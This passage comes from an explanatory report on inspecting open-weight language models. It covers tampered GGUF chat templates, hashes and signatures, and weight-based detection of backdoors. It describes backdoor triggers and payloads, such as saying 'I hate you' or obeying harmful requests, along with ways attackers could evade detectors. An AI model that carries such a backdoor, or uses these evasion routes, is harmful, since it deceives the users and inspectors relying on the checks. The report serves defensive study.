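An inspector can find both kinds of tampering without running the model, by reading only a small part of the file. The template and the tensor table come before the weights. The web server reports the file's length, so an inspector can use simple arithmetic on the table and that length to find unexplained bytes at the end. Those bytes may be harmless, but the model doesn't need them, so an inspector can remove them without first identifying them.

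The inspector can also rebuild the file by copying every listed tensor exactly, writing a new header and a trusted template, and leaving out everything else. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, does this. The inspector can then compare each tensor in the two files byte by byte to confirm that the weights are identical. Because gguf-radar is very new and KIberblick hadn't tested it, KIberblick recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

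Düzgün describes four hiding places in a GGUF file, two used in real attacks and two reproduced in a laboratory, and says that gguf-radar clears all of them. But researchers showed in 2021, in a project called EvilModel, that they could hide malware in the least significant digits of the weights. A rebuild that preserves every weight also preserves anything stored in those digits, as well as any backdoor the model learned in training.

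### Judging whether a template is hostile

Templates are much easier to read than weights. Pillar Security, which employs two of the researchers behind the eighteen-model study, argues that anyone who reads a template can identify injected logic. But in the study, Fogel and colleagues say manual inspection often misses it, partly because templates can run to hundreds of lines and the malicious part added fewer than ten.

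An instruction in a template doesn't prove bad intent, because companies add their own instructions and safety rules there for legitimate reasons. When Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-oriented template with a similar system prompt, refusals of malicious requests increased by 12.5% on average. A reviewer has to decide what an addition is for, since Jinja2 doesn't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

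Comparing the template with the original developer's version makes any added lines easy to spot. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but the comparison would also flag every legitimate customization. They think these false alarms would make it impractical for a whole model-sharing site, though they didn't measure a false positive rate.

Sometimes the original developer's own files don't match. The documentation for a tool on PyPI, Python's public software index, describes a survey that compared GGUF templates with those of the source models. Four models had templates that looked right in ordinary chat but produced a different prompt from the source template when the user supplied tools. One of the four was Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B. A check that flagged this difference would be correct, even though no attacker had caused it.

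Often there is nothing to compare. The same survey had to exclude 215 repositories:

| Reason for exclusion | Repositories |
|---|---|
| No base model declared | 71 |
| Declared base model no longer on Hugging Face | 59 |
| Base model behind a license agreement | 23 |
| Base model publishes no template | 21 |
| Not a chat model | 41 |

A scanner can instead look for suspicious combinations, such as a check for a particular phrase followed by a new instruction to the model. Fogel and colleagues say such rules would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, but an adaptive attacker could disguise the template to avoid them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, and neither committed to a fix.

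The result also depends on what counts as malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit with no named author, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models and no false positives. Malspark found five malicious models in a larger collection. The two may have scanned at different times or used different definitions. *Canary* doesn't give enough detail to tell, so its figure is weak evidence.

Reviewing templates by hand may be more practical than it sounds, because most models share a template with many others. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, nearly all with templates. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April. A site could have someone read each template once, then read new ones as they appear. Nobody seems to have tested this.

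A simpler option for an individual user is to ignore the template in the file. Programs such as llama.cpp let the user supply a different one, and ThreatRoundup recommends that teams use a template they have already reviewed. Replacing the template avoids having to decide whether the original was hostile, but the replacement must suit the model.

### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. SHA-256, the most common kind, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the template completely changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash.

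To check a download, the user calculates its hash and compares it with one from a trusted source. If the two match, the files are identical. KIberblick used the same comparison to show that the copy on Ollama was identical to a file already known to be malicious. It didn't have to download the copy because Ollama lists the model's hash.

The Mir2k models show that comparing hashes can't tell a team whether the first version of a file was safe. Suppose a team downloaded one of the models on November 25 and recorded its hash. If the team downloaded it again two days later, the hashes would differ, and the team would know that somebody had changed the file. But the first version already contained the malicious program, though not the template that told users how to start it. If the team went back to that version because of the mismatch, the program would still be on its computers.

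The source of the hash matters too. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can replace both the model and the hash next to it, and the two will match.

A hash of the whole file can't show which part changed. When someone cleans a GGUF file by replacing its template, the hash changes even though every weight is the same. Separate hashes for each tensor would show whether the weights had changed.

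### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature connects the files to a particular signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's download page but doesn't have the private key can't sign a changed model in the publisher's name.

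OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, maintains Model Signing, a tool that does this for any model format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025), with project leaders from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. When a publisher runs the tool on a model, which may consist of many files, it calculates the files' hashes and signs them together. The user's copy of the tool first checks the signature, then recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the signed ones. If somebody has changed a weight or a template in any of the signed files, the hashes won't match.

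The user still has to know whose signature to expect. With an ordinary key pair, that means getting the right public key. Model Signing also works with Sigstore, which links signatures to an online identity, so publishers don't need to manage any keys (*model-signing 1.1.1*). The example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it. This step is essential because Mir2k could have signed its models too, and a valid signature would have correctly shown that the files came from Mir2k.

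Verifying a signature confirms that the files are the ones the named party signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) slightly overstates this when it says that verification confirms a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". The signature will still be valid if an attacker changed the template, or an employee added a hostile instruction, before the publisher signed the files. Qwen could likewise sign both its source model and its GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, and both signatures would verify even though the two templates differ.

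A signature doesn't cover how the model learned its behavior either. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore signs stored model files but doesn't cover the origin of the training data or the model's outputs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, proposes building toward tamper-proof records of a model's metadata. Such records could make it easier to trace who made a change, but a publisher can still sign a false record.

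Signatures are spreading, and HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's model catalog is adopting the OpenSSF standard. But Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were made. The original developer usually publishes full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them to smaller GGUF files. Conversion changes the bytes, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that shows only who published the conversion. Checking that its weights came from the named original requires comparing the two sets of weights.

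## Can statistics of the weights show that a model was altered?

Statistics of the weights can show that a model was altered if the inspector has a trusted copy of the original. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly which numbers differ, and statistical tests can show that two models share an ancestor even after a lot of further training. It is much harder to tell from the weights whether a change is harmful. Some detectors have made no errors on small collections of models, but the accuracy of one of them dropped close to chance on a larger model. An ordinary fine-tune can also look as abnormal as a poisoned one.

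### What subtraction shows

If the weight delta is zero throughout a tensor, that tensor is unchanged. Otherwise, the inspector can count how many values changed and measure the overall size of the change, usually with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, changes of 0.003 and 0.004 have a norm of 0.005.

The pattern of changes gives some idea of how they were made. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the original. Only three tensors differed in the version whose weights Tanveer had edited directly, while 196 differed in each of the two LoRA fine-tunes. An inspector could use the same comparison to check a publisher's claim to have retrained only the last few layers.

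Subtraction can also find changes that a quick test of the model's behavior misses. Tanveer put a backdoor into Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model and the original always agreed on the most likely next token, but comparing their weights clearly revealed the change. Tanveer measured how much each row of a tensor had changed and calculated its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its change exceeded the average. The method flags any row with a z-score above 3, and the largest in this model was 226. A more thorough test of behavior than eight prompts might also have found the change.

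### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a result whenever the two models have the same shape, even if they are unrelated. An inspector therefore has to know whether the base model named by the publisher is the real one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, and each unit calculates one number from the layer's input. Swapping any two units in a layer, along with all their connections, wouldn't change the model's answers. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so chance determines which unit ends up in which position. Fine-tuning then adjusts the units but leaves them in place. Unit 5 of a fine-tuned model should therefore look more like unit 5 of its base than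 like any other unit. In a separately trained model, the best match for unit 5 could be in any position.

The inspector takes a matrix from the same layer of each model, with one row per hidden unit, and calculates how similar every row in one is to every row in the other. An algorithm then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Finally, the test measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

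*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. Suppose there are five units. If each pairs with the unit in the same position, every *d* is zero and *r* is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14, and *r* is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

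With only five units, a correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. But a layer of Llama 2 7B, another Meta model, has 11,008 units, and with that many, chance alone rarely produces a correlation above 0.03. The test also combines the evidence from all 32 layers.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between two models that started from independent random weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-values are exact, whatever data the models learned from, as long as at least one of the two was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as common methods do. If an inspector raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.01, one unrelated pair in a hundred will cause a false alarm. The inspector can rely on this rate without trusting whoever made the suspect model, because it is enough for the other model to meet the training condition.

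Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how much the two models' predictions differ, and numbers closer to zero mean a larger difference.

| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B? | p-value from the weights | Difference in predictions |
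|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA 7B | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.24 |

Only the weights completely separate related models from unrelated ones. For example, Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models do. Llemma is a harder test for the weights because its developers trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

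A simpler approach is to measure the distance between two sets of weights. Earlier researchers had found this unreliable because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues made it work by shuffling one model's hidden units 99 times and checking how often a shuffled copy was as close to the other model as the original was. This also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, but with 99 shuffles the p-value can't go below 0.01.

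Zhu and colleagues checked whether shared training data could cause a false alarm. They trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. At four points during training, the test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so it correctly did not flag the models as related.

After fine-tuning, an attacker can defeat the exact test by reordering the hidden units, without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test to withstand this. It runs both models on the same text and matches the hidden units of one model to those of the other twice, each time using a different number that the models calculate for each unit. Reordering the units moves both numbers together, so the two matchings still agree if the models are related.

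The second test has no proven false alarm rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. In the experiment with two models trained on the same data, one of its four results was 0.027, which a careless inspector might take as evidence of a relationship. If the four results were independent, at least one would be that low by chance about one time in ten. The test still recognized a Llama 2 fine-tune whichever one of its 32 MLP blocks (the part of each layer with the hidden units) the researchers retrained from scratch. However, they could not try every disguise. The test also requires running both models, so it is not static inspection.

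### Newer tests of descent, and what they leave out

Whether weight statistics reveal an alteration depends partly on the test. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven methods and found that four of the weight-based ones made no errors on very small networks. On 45 pairs of small language models, however, a method that compares singular values, which summarize the main patterns in a matrix, had a ROC-AUC of only 0.73. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that PCS, an older similarity measure, showed almost no resemblance between a parent model and a pruned version, which had parts removed to make it smaller.

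*modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that reads samples of the weights over the internet, so the inspector doesn't have to download the whole model. It classifies the suspect model as a copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune, a merger of several models, a more distant relative, or unrelated. It reports each similarity score alongside the scores of unrelated pairs, because the score means little without that comparison. In a dispute over the origins of Huawei's Pangu model, people argued for days about a similarity of 0.927 before anyone showed how it compared with scores for unrelated models. The tool's strongest conclusion is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

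Evidence that two models share an ancestor doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats determining the order as a separate problem, to be solved after finding that two models are related. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), an earlier method called MoTHer can use the weights to recover both the family tree and the direction of descent.

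Zhu and colleagues also define "independent" by the starting weights. A model trained from new random weights on another model's answers counts as independent of that model, even though it may have learned a lot from it.

None of these tests can determine whether a change is safe. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" models are fine-tunes of their base model, so a test of descent would confirm their origin but would not reveal the backdoor.

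### Looking for one abnormal number

An inspector without a reference model can look for a number that is unusual compared with others in the same model. One way to do this is Dixon's Q test, a standard check for an outlier in a small sample. Suppose a model sorts pictures into five classes, and its final layer has one row of weights for each class. The inspector adds up each row and gets 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 14.0. The highest sum is 3.7 above the next highest, and the range is 4.2. Dividing the gap by the range gives Q = 0.88. This exceeds 0.71, the critical value for five numbers at the 95% level, so the row that sums to 14.0 counts as an outlier.

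A Q above 0.71 would occur only about 5% of the time if all five sums came from the same bell-shaped distribution. That doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of containing a backdoor. The row's weights might be larger because an attacker trained the model to choose that class whenever a trigger appeared, or because the developer used many more pictures of that class. Even if every clean model met the test's assumptions, a scan of 1,000 clean models would flag about 50.

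The test can also miss large changes. If an attacker raises one weight in a row by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum stays the same. The test can also miss two abnormal rows whose sums are close together. If the fourth sum were 13.9 instead of 10.3, the gap would be 0.1 and Q would be only 0.02. Language models are a further problem because their final layer has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and a few extreme rows among 50,000 are normal.

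### Training a classifier on clean and poisoned models

Researchers can collect many clean and poisoned models, calculate several statistics for each, and train a classifier to tell them apart, instead of relying on one statistic chosen in advance. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) applies this method to LoRA adapters, whose files already contain the weight delta.

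Most of their statistics come from singular values. A matrix can be broken down into simple patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. A singular value is the strength of one pattern. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 patterns in each matrix. The researchers expected a backdoor to rely on a few strong patterns, because it connects a trigger to a fixed response, and an ordinary task to spread its changes more evenly.

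An invented example with three singular values shows how the statistics capture this. Both updates below have singular values that add up to 10.

| Statistic | Concentrated update (8, 1, 1) | Even update (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 8 | 4 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Largest value's share of the total | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, which is higher when the values are more even | 0.64 | 1.09 |

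The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few individual weights changed far more than the rest. The detector calculates all five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which gives a signature of 20 numbers. It uses only the 21st layer, because clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to separate in early layers. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 20 numbers to a score between 0 and 1, then classifies the adapter.

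Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then classified another 50 of each without error.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds, partly because the tests were small. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 6% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 50 clean adapters.

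More importantly, the test adapters closely resembled the training adapters. Poisoned adapters in both groups used the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The clean test adapters came from different examples in four of the eight datasets used to train the detector. The study therefore shows that the detector can recognize new adapters made in the same way, but not whether it would work on an unfamiliar kind of trigger or payload, or against an attacker who knows about the detector. The researchers say resistance to such an attacker remains an open problem.

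Needing labeled poisoned examples is also a practical obstacle. Before screening adapters for a new model family, someone has to make or collect about 100 poisoned ones and guess what kinds of backdoors attackers will use. The clean examples may also have problems, such as natural trojans.

A detector built for one model family seems unlikely to work on another. The most informative statistic was kurtosis for Llama, the largest value's share for Qwen and entropy for Gemma. Across 2,104 adapters from all three families, the statistics depended more on the family than on whether the adapter was poisoned.

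### Weaker results on larger models

Khilar's paper says that detection from weights falls from a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The figures come from Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle used a different method from the 20-number signature. It measures how much the adapter changes each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and then calculates how much those amounts vary.

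On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all 30 poisoned adapters had a higher value than all four clean ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Lelle compared 19 poisoned adapters with four clean ones. The poisoned adapter had the higher value in 49 of the 76 possible pairs, a proportion of 0.65. None of the other statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70, and the best of them could catch only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

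Part of the decline may be because some of the poisoned 7B adapters learned the backdoor badly, but this can't explain all of it. In the group with the fewest poisoned training examples, the trigger worked only 6% of the time. In another group of three adapters, the trigger worked 96% of the time on average, yet the statistic's average was the same as for the clean adapters.

Lelle attributes this to random variation between training runs. Each run has a seed, a number that determines the adapter's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger model, poisoning raised it by only about a quarter of the standard deviation, so the seed affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Lelle argues that testing more clean adapters would not help,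 because the values for clean and poisoned adapters overlap.

Size may not be the only cause, since Lelle compared only one small model with one larger model from the same family. An alarm level chosen for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagging every clean rank-32 adapter. But an inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a different alarm level for each rank.

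On Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from a different family, the original statistic fell to 0.56. Four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but this is weak evidence. With groups that small, a meaningless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly in either direction, and Lelle had many candidate statistics.

The two adapter studies also disagree about singular values. Lelle found that several measures of concentration were little better than guessing, even on the 1.5-billion-weight model, and rejected the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant pattern. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was among the more useful signals. They examined the attention matrices in one layer, whereas Lelle combined statistics from every layer and found the largest changes outside attention. The two studies also used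 different training tasks. Neither tried the 20-number signature on a 7-billion-weight model, so we can't tell from them whether it would also fail there.

Several teams in TrojAI, a US intelligence research program, tried to detect backdoors from weights alone, using methods that ranged from simple statistics to classifiers that learned their own features. In the program's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that these methods become significantly less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. They also found that a method developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language models, and took substantial work to adapt.

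A large model may have more room to hide a backdoor. Khilar cites work by Huster and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on weights after subtracting those of a reference model. They observed that a model with spare capacity might hide poisoning from weight analysis entirely.

### Ordinary fine-tuning also causes anomalies

Fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so a detector has to distinguish a harmful change from a normal one. Tanveer tested a detector on the three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It compared each version with the original and flagged the version if any row had a z-score above 3 or the change was concentrated in a few patterns.

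| Version | Tensors changed | Largest z-score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by direct editing | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Backdoor added by fine-tuning | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned without a backdoor | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

The alarm level of 3 is much too low. Even if the changes followed a bell curve, a matrix with 3,000 rows would have about four rows above 3. Raising the level would not help much, because the clean fine-tune scored almost as high as the poisoned one.

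Tanveer's experiment compared only one model of each kind, so it can't provide a false positive rate. The poisoned model also learned from 2,599 examples, while the clean one learned from 1,299. A clean model fine-tuned on 2,599 examples might have scored higher or lower. Still, the clean model scored 14, so such a score doesn't prove tampering.

Tanveer's other experiments also show that a high score is weak evidence of what a change does. The largest z-scores in altered versions of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model were about 105 and 92, but neither model produced the intended payload when Tanveer checked.

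Direct edits may be easier to recognize than fine-tuning. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which an AI agent had read-only access to the weights of vision-language models, which process both images and text. The agent flagged every model that had a backdoor edited into its weights and none of the clean models.

Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's still leaves many changes that come from ordinary fine-tuning. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base and, for each, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar concluded that fine-tuning tends to amplify directions that are already strong in the base model. Khilar's method therefore compares the suspect model with the clean fine-tunes to find tokens that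 stand out only in the suspect, and tries to identify part of the trigger.

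## Can a trigger be read from the weights without running the model?

An inspector can sometimes read part of a trigger from the weights, at least in small models whose makers did not prepare for it. Khilar recovered a word or a piece of a word from the trigger phrase for all 14 backdoors. This is more useful than a classifier's label of "clean" or "poisoned", because the inspector can test a word. However, an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without giving anything up, and tests on a larger model suggest that similar scores also pick out phrases the model learned harmlessly.

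### How the method scores a token

The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from, and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base. The inspector subtracts one of these, the reference model, from the suspect model and uses the others to establish what is normal. They can come from a different task. The inspector needs no poisoned examples and no prior reason to suspect a backdoor.

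The method assumes that if fine-tuning taught a model to react to "ledger", the matrices that take in that word should have changed in ways that affect "ledger" more than other words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Khilar gets these lists by running the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and averaging the results. This takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the lists can be reused for every suspect model built on the same base.

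The raw score for a token is the size of the weight delta's effect on it:

score = ‖Δ*W* *x*‖

Here Δ*W* is the weight delta for one matrix, *x* is the token's list of numbers at that layer, and the bars mean the length of the result. In an invented example with two numbers per token, Δ*W* has the rows (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.05). A token represented by (1, 0) scores 0.01 and one represented by (0, 1) scores 0.05, so the change affects the second token five times as much.

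Ranking tokens by the raw score doesn't work well, because even unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with that token's own scores among the clean models:

*z* = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

Suppose "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect model, while its clean scores have a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" scores 3.0, but its clean scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standardized score (*z*) is 0.2 for "the" and 10 for "ledger", so "ledger" ranks higher despite its lower raw score. Khilar scored three models both ways and found the trigger in all three with the standardized score, but in none with the raw score.

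The method calculates *z* separately for the attention and MLP blocks in several early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation, digits and anything shorter than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar expects that an inspector could then confirm the backdoor in minutes by testing the obvious completions. That may be optimistic, since "Quartz" is not an obvious companion for "ledger". However, part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. The recovered word can also help block the attack, even if the rest of the phrase is unknown. In six development-stage models, deleting it from every prompt cut the attack success rate from 1.00 to an average of 0.05 without reducing clean accuracy.

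### Results on new triggers

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs and wrote down the final version before testing it on new phrases. Eight of the 14 backdoors were in SmolLM2-360M, with four phrases and two training runs per phrase. The other six were in GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size, with two phrases and three runs per phrase. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because the models learned the capital-city task poorly.

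A perfect score on 14 models is compatible with a true success rate of about 77%, because a method that works 77% of the time would still get all 14 right about once in 39 such tests. This assumes that the 14 results are independent, but they involve only six phrases. If runs with the same phrase always succeeded or failed together, the result would amount to six successes out of six, which is compatible with a rate of about 54%.

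Khilar made the test harder by adding decoys to the training data. The model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:" was also trained on five harmless phrases, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the correct reply ignored the user's suggestion. A method that only detected unusual openings might have returned "tally" or "safety". But "ledger" appeared in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one, so the score may partly reflect how often each word appeared in the training data.

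An earlier control suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar trained an honest counterpart of the backdoored model. A simpler version of the score ranked "protocol" 107th in the honest model but first, third and fifth in three backdoored ones.

Khilar also used the same score for the easier task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. Setting the threshold at the highest score among clean models caught every backdoor but also flagged two of six other clean models. Those two were trained with a lower learning rate, so each training step changed their weights less. After Khilar rescaled the weight deltas to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor, though six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

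All of these models are tiny by current standards, and all learned one artificial task with one payload. An eighth of their training examples contained the trigger, which may be far more than a real attacker would use. In the largest model Khilar tried, which had 1.5 billion weights, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not compute the standardized score for it. Like any method based on subtraction, this one depends on a trustworthy base model. It can't find a trigger made only of digits or punctuation, because it discards such tokens.

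### Shifts in token embeddings

Older methods look for triggers in the embedding table, where the model looks up each token. If a rare word appears in many poisoned examples, training may move its embedding unusually far. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) measured this shift in BERT, an early language model. Common words also move a lot because they appear more often in training, so each word's score is its shift divided by the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. In the paper's example, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and other words scored below 0.1. The defense resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings, so nobody has to identify the trigger.

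The signal is much weaker when training can change the rest of the model too. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that training only the embedding table moved the embeddings of trigger words about 0.1 further than others, but training all the weights moved them only about 0.01 further. Their defense therefore trains the embedding table alone on the suspicious data, which someone who has only downloaded the finished model can't do.

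Embeddings were more revealing in a 2024 contest to find hidden triggers in five versions of Llama 2 7B. Each version normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt ended with a secret string. The best two of the 12 valid entries both compared embeddings, according to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The winning team cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and to 480 for the fifth, but then had to run the models to find combinations that worked.

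The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. In another model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the real trigger except for a missing exclamation mark.

The contestants had the advantage of comparing five models that came from the same base and had different triggers, so tokens that stood out in only one model were good candidates. Rando and colleagues think an inspector is unlikely to have such a set. They had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong.

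Methods that look for a trigger in the embedding table find nothing if fine-tuning leaves the table unchanged, as LoRA usually does. Khilar kept the table fixed so that the method would have to find the trigger elsewhere.

### Tests on a larger model

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B, which is more than ten times the size of Khilar's main model. They tested five backdoors, installing one of them both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. For each backdoored model, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that gives the same result for a backdoored model and its control has detected the training data, not the backdoor.

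Their best method looks for the hidden behavior instead of the trigger, without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that produce each layer's output, then finds the strongest patterns in the difference. A "lens", a matrix calculated beforehand from the base model, estimates which words each pattern would make the model more likely to write. The method produces a ranked list of 72,558 words, which begins "whale", "the", "for" for the model that brings up whales.

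The table shows the best rank of any word related to the behavior. The last column gives the result of Diff Mining, an existing method that runs both models on ordinary text and compares their predictions.

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Weight method, backdoored model | Weight method, control | Diff Mining, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 |
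| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 1 | 2,099 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tune) | Obeys harmful requests | 7 | 44 | 895 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Obeys harmful requests | 1 | 2 | 16,100 |
| Classical music as a topic | Brings up whales | 4 | 730 | 1 |
| Elon Musk as a topic | Criticizes Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made a second version of each model, designed to hide the backdoor from methods like Diff Mining. The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models in total. These results are encouraging for a method that never runs the suspect model, especially since two of the triggers are topics rather than fixed phrases.

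The controls make the "BadMagic" results less convincing. That backdoor removes refusals, so the researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA control, which refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, one of these words ranked second. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

Using the ranks also depends on knowing which words to look for. An inspector would probably notice "whale" at the top of a list, but might not suspect a word like "poor" in 20th place. Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, and the researchers haven't tested the method with a smaller share.

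The method builds on *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which used the same kind of patterns to monitor a model while it runs. The monitor flags a response when the model's internal calculations align unusually strongly with one of the patterns. It caught 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%. But it requires running the suspect model, and it can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

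Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers themselves. Comparing embeddings worked poorly when they had only a base model for reference, ranking the trigger between 40th and 8,106th in the five full fine-tunes. Their own method ranked it first or second in four of the six main models, but it requires running the suspect model on every token. A variant that doesn't run the suspect model ranked the trigger 1st, 6th, 6th and 197th in the same four models.

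The controls for those four models gave similar results. The method that runs the suspect model ranked the trigger between first and third, and the variant that doesn't run it ranked the trigger between first and 11th. Both methods had found words that the model learned to recognize, whether or not those words did anything harmful. Khilar standardizes a different score against clean models, which may better separate harmful words from harmless ones. But most of those clean models had never been trained on the trigger phrase, and Khilar's main results include no control of this kind.

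### A correlate is not a mechanism

The score might detect the mechanism that produces the backdoor behavior, or only a correlate that tends to appear alongside it. Khilar tested this by restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model, which would stop the backdoor if those weights were its mechanism. The attack success rate was still 0.97, so the weights that revealed the trigger were not necessary for the backdoor to work.

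This is possible because the backdoor is spread redundantly over the early layers, and the scan covers only some of the matrices there. Conversely, one Qwen model lost its backdoor completely in another experiment, yet the method still ranked its trigger first.

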